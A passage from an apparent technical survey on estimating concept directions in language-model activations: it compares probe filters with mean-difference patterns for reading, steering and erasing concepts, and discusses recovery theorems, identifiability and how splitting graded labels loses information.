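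The activations and labels would be identical under both accounts, so a researcher can't distinguish the accounts by collecting more of this data. The researcher has to change the activation and measure the model's behavior.

If the behavior depends on the activation only through w·h, a small steering vector of a given length changes it most when it points along the filter, w. Steering along the pattern, Σw, would still push the behavior the right way, because w·Σw is the variance of the reading and so is positive, but its effect would be the filter's effect multiplied by the cosine between the two vectors. This argument for steering with the filter assumes that the later layers use the same w that best predicts the label, but a probe may rely on coordinates that the later layers don't use.

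Erasure favors the pattern under both accounts. Removing the component along the filter sets h₁ to zero, but h₂ remains, and it has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so a new probe can recover much of the concept. Removing the component along the covariance direction leaves only a multiple of h₂ − 0.8h₁, which is uncorrelated with the label. LEACE, the erasure method, uses both vectors. It reads the concept with the filter and subtracts a matching multiple of the pattern:

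h′ = h − (w·h) Cov(h, y) / (w·Cov(h, y))

In the example, this turns (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂ − 0.8h₁).

### Evidence on reading

In theory, if two groups of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, the filter is the best direction for reading, because no other score has a higher AUROC than projection onto this discriminant direction. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the direction from fewer examples than dimensions.

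*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests a family of directions between the two:

w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ_W is the average covariance matrix within the groups. It differs from Σ only by a multiple of the outer product of μ₁ − μ₀ with itself. This difference changes the length of w but not its direction, so w moves through the same directions as in ridge regression as λ varies. The study reports λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per coordinate, and covers 13 penalties from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference. It tests truthfulness, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

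In all six combinations of model and concept, reading was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Reading was also worse with penalties far below τ, as expected when the data can't determine the full inverse.

This gap is much wider than in AxBench, where the two methods tied on an easier detection task. True and false answers to the same question share most of their words, and the activations vary for many reasons unrelated to truth. Correcting for covariance should help most under these conditions.

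The mean difference can also be hard to estimate. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 language models, with about 250 contrast pairs per concept. To test the mean difference's stability, Henry split the pairs in half, computed it on each half, and compared the two vectors. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.97 in seven models from several families. In Gemma-2-2B it was 0.76, even though a probe trained on half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999. Henry attributes the lower similarity to Gemma-2 spreading each contrast over many dimensions, so that averaging needs more examples.

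An inaccurate pattern also works poorly for erasing a concept. Projecting out the estimated mean difference left a new probe's AUROC unchanged at about 0.95 on Gemma-2-2B, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64 on GPT-2.

A concept's direction also changes across layers. Henry divided each network into stretches of layers around the points where a concept's two groups are furthest apart. The mean differences at the first and last layers of a stretch had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Comparing a filter from one layer with a pattern from another would mostly measure this change in direction.

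### Evidence on steering

The widest gap between reading and steering appears in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), where models solved math problems in steps, each under a heading that marked it as reasoning or code. The researchers subtracted the average activation at the code headings from the average at the reasoning headings. To discourage the model from running code, they added this difference to its activations whenever it was about to write a heading.

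On Llama-3.1-70B, they compared this vector with four others of the same length, using 200 held-out problems:

| Direction | AUROC for heading type | Tool calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 | 0.695 |
| Mean difference, each coordinate divided by its variance | 0.961 | 0.405 | 0.690 |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 0.695 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 | 0.740 |
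| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 0.735 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly, but it reduced tool calls by only 26% compared with the random direction, while the mean difference reduced them by 86%. Correcting for each coordinate's variance while ignoring correlations between coordinates slightly improved reading but worsened steering.

The result covers one model, one layer and one kind of tool, and every vector had the same length. A longer probe vector might have worked as well as the mean difference, perhaps with no more side effects on the rest of the output. A fair comparison has to match the vectors on side effects instead of length.

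*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measures each direction's steering effect at the strength that produces a fixed, small side effect. The side effect is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, measured as KL divergence. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones.

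The table gives the effect of three directions in the family as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The last column shows the result for λ = τ when the texts for reading and steering have the same format.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
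| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. In a sweep over ten depths, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction that read best had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, and no direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference.

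For sentiment, intermediate directions seemed to steer 27–56% better than the mean difference when the vectors came from the first 120 words of each review and the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When both used the same short text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also steered much less well with matched texts, although larger penalties, between 3τ and 32τ, now gave the best reading.

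The one large exception was truthfulness in Gemma with matched texts, mainly because the mean difference steered weakly there. Its effect dropped from 0.56 to 0.19 when the steering prompt no longer contained an instruction. So the mean difference isn't always a strong steering vector, even where it beats the filter.

These results can test the argument for steering with the filter. If behavior depended on the activation only through the filter, the mean difference would have less effect for its length than the filter. The study instead assumes that only the component along the mean difference matters. The directions that read best had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times its length, so the assumption predicts that they will steer weakly. Across all 14 directions, predicted and measured effects had correlations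 of 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions were too low for Gemma and for the intermediate sentiment directions, so other components also have some effect. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the predictions were close for most directions.

Estimation error may explain part of the filter's weakness in steering. If half of a filter's squared length lies in directions where activations barely vary, that half hardly affects its readings, because the projection onto those directions is almost constant. But if those directions also have no effect on behavior, a unit vector along the filter steers only 71% as well as it would without them. A probe can therefore detect a concept very well even when much of its length contributes nothing to steering, and accuracy on held-out examples would not reveal this.

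### Reading with one vector and steering with the other

A researcher can use more than one vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also tests a concept called "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question once without random sampling and five times with it, and the label was 1 if all six answers were wrong. Adding the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. But the models also withdrew some correct answers, 7% of them in Llama.

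In a second version, the researchers first applied the filter to each question and added the mean difference only if the reading was high. In Llama, the share of correct answers lost fell from 7% to 2%, and 65% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors remained. In Qwen, the loss fell from 3% to 0.8%, and 84% of the extra abstentions remained. Gemma lost few correct answers either way. Steering every question more gently also protects correct answers, so it is fairest to compare the two methods at an equal loss. At equal loss, abstentions on uncertain errors rose by 29 points with the filter and 25 without it in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma.

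For this concept, the filter also worked reasonably well as a steering vector. It raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 32 points in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the mean difference.

### Probes restricted to directions that affect the output

If probes steer badly because they lie partly along directions that have no effect on the later layers, removing those directions from the probes should improve steering. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

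They measure a concept's expression as the total probability of the tokens that typically express it. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation, p the model's next-token probabilities, and r a vector with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token. For a small steering vector v, the change in the concept's probability is approximately the covariance between r and Jv across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. That covariance is a product of three factors:

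SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much the vector changes the output at all. Responsiveness depends only on the context and is low if the concept's tokens have almost no probability before steering. Alignment is how well the change favors the concept's tokens over others. In a test on 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it.

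Only capacity and alignment depend on the vector. The squared capacity of v is vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ and F is the covariance matrix of a token drawn from p. G is also the average outer product of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, so it is an AGOP for the model's whole output instead of a single label. Most of its weight falls on effectively 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. Difference-of-means vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes of the same length.

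Shafran and Geva built what they called a causal probe by averaging G over the training examples, taking the top eigenvectors of that average (up to 128), and training a linear probe restricted to the space those eigenvectors span. On steering scores that combine concept strength with text fluency, the median improvement over an ordinary probe was 118% for Gemma-2-9B, 57% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

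The causal probes often matched the difference of means, so the restriction closed much of the gap but gave little advantage over plain averaging. The experiment still supports the explanation that part of an ordinary probe's length lies along directions that have no effect. Averaging avoids many of those directions without computing gradients, perhaps because directions in which activations vary a lot tend to be ones that the later layers use.

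The study also gives a reason to doubt that any fixed vector is best. For each context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction with the highest alignment for a given concept. In most models, the directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2. A direction from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. These results are hard to reconcile with a behavior that depends on the activation through a single filter. The test is imperfect because their formula also adjusts for how strongly each direction affects the rest of the output, which varies with the context.

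### When the two directions coincide

In some datasets, the choice of direction makes little difference. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty and compassion with the weight vector of a logistic regression. They report that this vector was close to the mean difference at every layer for both traits. When a system prompt told Llama to deceive, steering raised its honesty scores to between 62 and 77 out of 100 at the best layers.

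Their training data may explain the agreement. For honesty, they used 50 scenarios, each with one honest and one dishonest response from the model itself, and averaged the activations over each response. Pairing removes differences in topic between the groups, and averaging over tokens removes much of the remaining variation, so regression has less to correct.

The fitting procedure can also keep the probe's weights close to the mean difference. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights predicts a probability of one half for every example, so its first gradient step is proportional to Σ(yᵢ − ½)hᵢ. When the groups are of equal size, this step points exactly along the mean difference. A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the final weights near that direction. With graded labels and squared error, if the weights start at zero and the constant starts at the average score, the first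 step points along Cov(h, y). A "probe direction" can thus lie anywhere between pattern and filter, depending on settings that studies don't always report. Studies could show where it lies by reporting its cosine with the mean difference.

### From binary to graded labels

Algebraically, Cov(h, y) is the pattern of the least-squares filter whether the label y is a class or a score. When y is a score, ridge regression on it gives the family of directions between the pattern and the filter. But the experiments on tool use, truthfulness, sentiment and causal probes all used binary labels.

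The label closest to a graded one is "unknown", which reduces the outcomes of six answers to a yes or no. For this label, the filter steered almost as well as the mean difference in two of three models, so the gap may be smaller for labels related to confidence. But the model already declined to answer most questions in the positive group, so the vector mainly separated abstentions from correct answers rather than distinguishing degrees of confidence.

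The studies of birth years and verb bias used numerical labels, but they don't answer the question either, because neither compared a filter with its pattern.

Which vector steers better probably depends on where the label comes from. Truthfulness, sentiment and harmfulness are properties of the text, which favors the covariance direction. Other labels, such as the log-probability margin between two fixed tokens, are computed from the activation by the later layers. For these, a regression that recovers the direction those layers use should steer better than the covariance direction, the reverse of the result for truthfulness.

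The equal-side-effect test would need few changes to work for graded labels. The researcher would replace the difference of means with Cov(h, y), steer held-out prompts along each direction in the ridge family, and measure the average change in the score. The same vector can raise entropy on some prompts and lower it on others, so for entropy the researcher would also have to examine the change for each prompt.

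## What the recovery theorems assume and whether activations satisfy it

A steering experiment shows how well a vector works on the prompts tested. A recovery theorem guarantees that, if its assumptions hold, the estimate approaches a specific direction or subspace as the number of examples grows. The theorems behind averaging, regression and the subspace methods have different targets and make different assumptions about the activation h and the link.

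### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What it recovers | Condition on h | Condition on the link | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, or Cov(h, y) | The vector v in h = cv + r | r is independent of the concept c and the score | The score rises or falls with c overall | Picks up anything else that correlates with the score; gives zero for symmetric links |
| Least squares | β in a single-index model | Linearity condition; invertible Σ | The best straight-line fit has a nonzero slope | Gives the wrong direction if the linearity condition fails; gives zero for symmetric links |
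| Sliced inverse regression | Part or all of the central subspace | Linearity condition; invertible Σ | The slice averages differ along every relevant direction | Misses symmetric effects; can add irrelevant directions |
| Sliced average variance estimation | The whole central subspace | Linearity condition and constant conditional variance | Almost any | Mistakes unequal variances for signal |
| Principal Hessian directions | Directions along which the expected score curves | Normal distribution | Curved | Misses linear effects |
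| AGOP | The central mean subspace | None if the gradients are exact | Smooth, and varies along every relevant direction | Inherits the errors of the fitted predictor; misses directions that change only the noise |

The AGOP requires no condition on h, but only if the gradients are exact. When the researcher has to fit the predictor, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues assumes that the input coordinates are independent and each equal to −1 or 1, which is not true of activations.

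Least squares needs the linearity condition only because the link is unknown. If the expected score is a linear function of h, least squares recovers β for any distribution of h with an invertible covariance matrix. The linearity condition matters for behavioral labels because their links are rarely straight lines.

Contour regression, which Ghojogh and colleagues describe, compares pairs of examples with nearly equal scores. Such pairs should differ less than usual along the relevant directions. The method assumes an elliptical distribution but not a constant conditional variance. It would fail in the toy model of entropy, however, because logits of 3 and −3 give the same entropy, so pairs with equal entropy have an average squared difference of 10 along β, the same as random pairs. Minimum average variance estimation searches for the projection that predicts the score with the smallest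 squared error. Its theorem doesn't restrict the shape of the distribution, but the search is hard in thousands of dimensions.

### When the linearity condition holds

The linearity condition requires the average activation at a given reading u = β·h to be a linear function of u. It holds for every β if the activations have a normal distribution or another elliptical distribution, meaning one whose density is constant on each of a set of nested ellipsoids. Ghojogh and colleagues note that, conversely, only elliptical distributions satisfy the condition for every β.

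Activations are unlikely to have an exactly elliptical distribution, but Peter Hall and Ker-Chau Li showed in 1993 that the linearity condition still holds approximately for most directions when d is large. Intuitively, the projection onto a typical direction sums thousands of small contributions, so by the central limit theorem it tends to be close to normal. *Peter Hall's work on high-dimensional data and classification* (2016) explains that linear regression can therefore often be expected to find roughly the right direction even when the link is nonlinear. Leeb (2013), in *On the conditional distributions of low-dimensional projections from high-dimensional data*, proved a similar result for the conditional variance, which second-moment methods need.

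But "most directions" means most drawn at random, and a concept direction is not random. If training has taught a network to separate harmful from harmless requests along β, the distribution of activations along β may have two peaks, which makes β a likely exception. Steinberger and Leeb (2014) state in *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections* that their methods can't determine whether a particular direction is an exception for a particular distribution.

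Steinberger and Leeb's guarantee requires the number of directions to be small compared with log d, which is only 8.2 for d = 3,584. Even for a single direction, in the best case the theorem allows, their explicit bound on the share of exceptional directions drops below 1 only when d exceeds about 10²⁴. They don't know whether their bounds are tight, so the true share may be tiny at d = 3,584. The theorem makes the linearity condition plausible for activations but gives no usable error estimate.

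### What strains the condition in transformer activations

Prompts on different topics, such as chemistry, cooking and programming, may form separate clusters of activations. As the reading u increases, the average activation can then jump from one cluster to another instead of moving along a line. Many small clusters in varied positions could still look nearly normal along most directions, so a dataset built from a few topics or templates is more worrying.

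In many transformers, a few coordinates also take values far larger than the rest. If 3,584 coordinates are uncorrelated and one has 10,000 times the variance of each of the others, that coordinate supplies about 74% of the reading's variance for a typical direction. The reading's distribution then has roughly the same shape as that coordinate's, and the argument from thousands of small contributions no longer applies. Steinberger and Leeb's bound for the original activations also grows with the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Σ.

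Normalization layers can make the single-index model fail for raw activations. Most language models rescale each activation h to a standard size before the next computation. If the later layers compute a score from β·h/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h, then two examples with the same β·h can have different scores. Storing activations after the normalization step avoids this, because the single-index model holds for the normalized activations. Their fixed length doesn't in itself violate the linearity condition, since points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it exactly.

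When the covariance of the activations is nearly singular, the data don't fully pin down β. If activations don't vary along some direction, adding that direction to β doesn't change any prediction. Researchers often work around this by keeping only the top principal components. Under the linearity condition, least squares then recovers the part of β within those components but not the rest.

### A counterexample with two clusters

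In the following example, least squares gives the wrong direction however many examples the researcher collects. Let h₁ represent harmfulness and h₂ the topic. Four kinds of prompt are equally common:

| Topic | h₁ | Average h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | −3 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Cooking | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chemistry | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

The coordinate h₂ also contains independent normal noise with variance 0.05. The score depends only on h₁ and always rises with it, so β is (1, 0). The linearity condition fails because the average of h₂ given h₁ jumps from −1 to 1 between the clusters and stays flat within them.

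Least squares gives (0.07, 0.20), which is 71 degrees from β. The score also jumps between the clusters, and h₂ fits this jump better than a straight line in h₁ does. Splitting the scores at the median before regressing increases the error to 84 degrees. The covariance direction, (0.75, 0.35), is 25 degrees from β.

Sliced inverse regression with one slice per score finds β, with an eigenvalue of 1. But it also returns an irrelevant direction with an eigenvalue of 0.8, which a researcher would have no obvious reason to discard.

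The exact AGOP gives β because the expected score doesn't change with h₂. The AGOP of a fitted predictor may be less accurate. The rule "0.5 + 0.05h₁, plus or minus 0.25 depending on the sign of h₂" gives the right score for all but about four prompts in a million. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost never include an exception, so the estimate depends on which of the two explanations the kernel favors.

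Fitting the regression within each topic recovers (1, 0). Replacing the scores with ranks also recovers it here, but only because the four levels of h₁ are evenly spaced and equally common. If the judge's scores had increased linearly with h₁, ordinary least squares would have recovered (1, 0) despite the clusters.

### Checks on real activations

A researcher can test the linearity condition directly for an estimated direction. The test has three steps:

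1. Sort the examples by their reading and cut them into bins.
2. Average the activations in each bin, and subtract the best straight-line fit of the activation on the reading.
3. Take the first principal component of what remains.

If the condition holds, only sampling noise remains. In the two-cluster example, the leftover values of h₂ are 0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. This test resembles a diagnostic by Li, which Leeb describes as finding the direction whose average is most nonlinear in a given reading. The test can miss violations of the condition because the estimated direction may already be wrong.

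A test with artificial labels doesn't have this problem. The researcher keeps the real activations, picks a direction β, computes β·h for each example, and passes the result through a curve that resembles the judge's compression. Each method's estimate can then be compared with β. Repeating the test on normally distributed vectors with the same mean and covariance separates the error due to the shape of the distribution from ordinary sampling error. The chosen direction should resemble a real concept, for example by separating topics to the same degree, because random directions are easier to recover.

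For contrast pairs, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) proposes a simpler check. It computes 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer, from 5 prompt pairs and 100 questions, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. A low average means that the vectors are widely scattered or form several groups, but it doesn't show which. For example, two equal groups at right angles give an average of 0.5, and so does one group with the right amount of random scatter. A low average should therefore be followed by a check for clusters.

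*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* gives some evidence that the separation between the two groups indicates whether their difference of means points along the true feature direction. Separation statistics strongly tracked this alignment in its synthetic experiments, where the true direction was known. They also predicted steerability in language models, but that evidence is correlational.

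*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also measures how linearly separable a concept is after the model's final normalization and output weights are applied. Across 24 families of binary concepts, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with the largest steering effect in three models. Some concepts were present in the activations but not linearly separable by this measure, and the difference of means failed to steer them.

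### Uniqueness given the activations and scores

Calling a vector "the harmfulness direction" can make any of three claims: that no other direction explains the scores equally well, that no other direction has the same effect when added to the activations, or that the direction represents harmfulness rather than something related to it. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others.

The first claim depends only on the joint distribution of h and y. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels, 2025) explains that the central subspace is unique whenever it exists, and that it exists if the possible values of h form a convex set (without gaps or dents). The same condition suffices for the central mean subspace. This condition assumes that no coordinate of h is an exact linear function of the others.

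Activations that form separate clusters violate the convexity assumption. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are both positive for every chemistry prompt and both negative for every cooking prompt, and a judge scores all chemistry prompts 1 and all cooking prompts 0. Either coordinate alone then predicts the score perfectly. The lines along h₁ and h₂ are both sufficient, but they intersect only at zero, so there is no central subspace. Nagler and colleagues consider this a conceptual difficulty with little practical relevance, since some sufficient subspace always exists. That is reasonable for prediction, but which sufficient subspace is chosen matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the vector represents harm or chemistry.

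Recovering a unique subspace does not determine the concept directions within it. If the directions for refusal and answer quality span a plane, any two linearly independent vectors in that plane also span it. The first eigenvector from a subspace method therefore need not match either concept's direction.

### Uniqueness given the model's behavior

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, address the second claim. They consider a researcher who can read and change activations at one layer. Two steering vectors are equivalent if adding either one produces the same output for every prompt and steering strength. Vectors that differ only in length count as the same direction.

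For small changes, the effect of adding αv on the output logits o is approximately linear:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ contains the logits without steering and J is again the matrix of the logits' derivatives. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for every number c, so infinitely many vectors that point in different directions have the same effect as v. More prompts don't remove this ambiguity if v₀ has no effect on any of them.

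The proof works only if such a v₀ exists. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and activations of about 4,000 dimensions, J has more than enough rows for no such v₀ to exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank of J is lower because outputs vary along relatively few dimensions. Vectors that differ by a direction that barely affects the output are then nearly, but not exactly, equivalent. Shafran and Geva's measurements support this weaker version, since about 1% of the dimensions accounted for most of a vector's capacity to change the output.

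They also argue that one can multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and put its inverse into the next layer's weights, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged but turns v into Av. This requires changing the weights, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't create a choice of vectors in a model with fixed weights.

Their experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B and three traits: formality, politeness and humor. For each trait, they computed a mean difference v from 50 contrast pairs, then made an altered vector by adding a random vector orthogonal to v. They steered responses to 100 new prompts with each vector and scored the responses by counting marker words and stylistic features. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference between the two was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, both below the 0.2 that is conventionally considered a small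 effect.

This is weak evidence for the proof's mechanism. The orthogonal vector alone scored between 96% and 101% as high as v. A vector that doesn't affect the later layers should have no effect alone, so it is more likely that steering with any vector barely changed the scores. The correlations between responses steered with the two vectors were also predicted to be high, but they ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. The researchers also estimate that only 20–25% of a random vector's squared length lies in directions that don't affect the output.

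Venkatesh and Kurapath list four kinds of extra structure that can restore uniqueness or at least reduce the ambiguity:

- Independent concepts. If h is a linear mixture of statistically independent concepts and at most one of them is normally distributed, independent component analysis recovers their directions, up to order and length.
- Sparsity. If v has few nonzero coordinates and J nearly preserves the length of all sparse vectors, only one sparse vector fits the observed effects.
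- Several environments. If irrelevant correlations change between datasets while the concept's effect stays the same, the researcher can discard directions that don't carry over. This narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single answer.
- Consistency across layers. A vector has to match its counterpart in the next layer, which excludes some directions that have no visible effect at one layer.

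They didn't test any of the four on language models, and they describe the assumptions about independence and sparsity as strong.

### Why a predictive subspace can still be well defined

The data can determine the estimates in the table even when steering can't identify a unique direction. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are independent, the score equals h₁, and the later layers use only h₁. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) has the same effect on the output, so steering can't distinguish them. But only (1, 0) predicts the score exactly, so least squares will find it.

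Conversely, if h₁ and h₂ are equal in every example, we can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1) using the data, but we can by steering, because only steering along (1, 0) changes the output.

The distribution of prompts and scores uniquely determines Cov(h, y). But the non-identifiability result implies that a vector that steers well need not be the only one that does, so its individual coordinates may have no meaning. A researcher can still choose a standard representative by removing the part of the vector that doesn't affect the output. This gives the shortest equivalent vector, though which vector is shortest depends on how the coordinates are scaled.

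### Whether the direction is the concept a person named

A stable and unique direction can still be labeled with the wrong concept. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the vector for warmth in Qwen3-8B had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy, 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care. To test whether such similar vectors were distinct, they split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 per side and computed a vector from each half. For each of the 1,036 concepts in all three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise.

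The warmth and empathy vectors are therefore different, but they are only 19 degrees apart, so a unit step along one also moves 0.943 units along the other. Even a precise estimate of either vector doesn't show whether readers would call the steered text warm or empathetic. The split-half test doesn't show this either, because both halves use the same concept description and the same generating models.

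Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to connect activations to concepts by assuming that hidden discrete concepts, such as topic or tense, generate both the context and the next token. If the context almost completely determines the concepts, and two further conditions hold, the final representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept given the context. This gives a concept direction a definite meaning. Without labels, however, many sets of concepts could produce the same mixture, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active in any context. Labels narrow down the possible sets, but the result is then only as specific as the labels.

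### Directions that vary from input to input

All the guarantees for a single vector assume that the same direction is right for every input. This assumption can fail even when a subspace method works perfectly. For example, let y = h₁h₂, where the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The AGOP recovers the plane of h₁ and h₂. But adding (1, 0) raises y when h₂ is positive and lowers it when h₂ is negative, and no other fixed vector raises y for every input either.

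*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers one account of such variation. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Changing a particular output so that it expresses the target concept therefore changes several concepts at once. The direct path from the original output to the changed one is the axis of the cylinder. The parts of the concepts' contributions perpendicular to this axis cancel out.

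Suppose the path is (2, 0), which could be the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept, or the other way around. A steering vector estimated from many examples will usually deviate from the path, say to (2, 0.5). This deviation favors the target in the first case and the other concept in the second, so the path alone shows how large the deviation is but not whether it helps. Gao and colleagues conclude that one can predict average trends in steering but not the outcome for a single input. Their hypothesis still gives each concept one fixed direction, so part of this uncertainty comes from not knowing those directions.

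*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) summarizes tests on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B. Around each input, some deviations from the path made the concept appear quickly and others delayed it. Larger deviations made the concept appear sooner, but the text also broke down sooner. Pushing only along the path gave the most stable output. This path is hard to use outside an experiment because finding it requires an output that already expresses the concept.

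Curvature is another possible reason that a concept's direction varies between inputs. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations into a space of polynomial features, moves them along the difference of means there, and converts the result back. The path is curved in the original space, so the local direction depends on the starting point. On Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, this method steered better than a straight line for many safety-related behaviors and emotional traits. On 512-dimensional synthetic data, its advantage grew with the curvature.

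To measure curvature in real activations, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders and compared the length of the shortest path along the data between two points with the straight-line distance between them in the autoencoder's compressed space. The ratio of the first to the second was often far above 1, but a high ratio doesn't by itself show curvature, because only the path length is in the units of the activations. An autoencoder that shrank a flat space by half would give a ratio of 2 everywhere. The steering results are better evidence for curvature.

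Input-dependent methods vary the steering direction with the input instead of using a single vector. *IDEEA* (2026) chooses a direction by matching the input to clusters of activations. The gradient of a fitted predictor is another option, since it can differ between inputs. But the AGOP theorem's guarantee covers only the subspace that these gradients span, so a researcher who steers with individual gradients has to test their effect on held-out prompts.

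## How much information graded labels add per example

Recovery theorems describe what happens with unlimited data, but most studies of concept directions use only a few hundred examples. With so few, sampling noise can cause much of the error. Graded labels reduce this noise because they record how strongly each example expresses the concept. For normally distributed scores, a short calculation gives the size of the benefit.

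### The cost of splitting a score

Suppose again that h = cv + r, where c is the level of the concept, v is its vector and r is independent of both c and the score. Take any weighted sum Σ aᵢhᵢ whose weights depend only on the scores and add up to zero. It equals

v Σ aᵢcᵢ + Σ aᵢrᵢ

The first term points along v and the second is noise. If T is the total variance of r, the expected squared length of the noise, relative to that of the first term, is

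T / (n ‖v‖² Var(c) Corr(a, c)²)

The weights therefore multiply the sample size n by their squared correlation with the concept level, which gives the effective number of examples.

If the score measures c exactly, weights proportional to the centered score have a correlation of 1 with c and lose no information. A median split gives every example a weight of the same size, positive or negative. For a standard normal score, the correlation between its sign and its value is the average absolute value, √(2/π) = 0.798. The square of this correlation, 2/π or about 64%, is the share of the information that the split keeps. So 1,000 split examples give about as much information as 640 graded ones, and matching 1,000 graded examples takes 1,571 split ones.

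When a researcher compares the top fraction f of examples with the bottom fraction f and drops the middle, the weights are 1, −1 and 0, with variance 2f. If m is the average score of the top group, the covariance between weight and score is 2fm, so the squared correlation is 2fm². For f = 0.27, m is 1.22 and the squared correlation is 81%. Smaller groups have more extreme scores but contain fewer examples, and for a normal distribution, f = 27% maximizes the squared correlation.

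Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, derived the same figures for a regression with one predictor and repeated the calculation for other distributions:

| Distribution of scores | Median split | Best share to keep at each end | Information kept with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 33% | 89% |
| Normal | 63% | 27% | 81% |
| Laplace (long tails) | 49% | 18% | 74% |
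| t with 4 degrees of freedom (long tails) | 52% | 21% | 69% |

Splitting graded labels into two groups loses more information when the label distribution has long tails, because a few extreme examples then carry much of the information and the split gives them the same label as the rest of their group.

A fixed threshold is usually worse than a median split. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that cutting a normal variable one standard deviation above its mean, which puts 16% of the examples in the upper group, keeps 44% of the information. A cut at 1.5 standard deviations keeps 27%. Most of the loss comes from having only two groups. A judge who uses five equally common grades keeps about 90% of the information if the spacing of the grades matches the average concept level in each.

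These percentages are based on every scored example. If scoring examples takes far fewer resources than storing their activations, it makes sense to store activations only for the highest and lowest scores. The top 100 and bottom 100 of 10,000 normally distributed scores provide as much information as 1,420 randomly chosen graded examples. This assumes that activations change linearly with the score all the way to the ends of the scale, and researchers can't check this if they store only the extremes.

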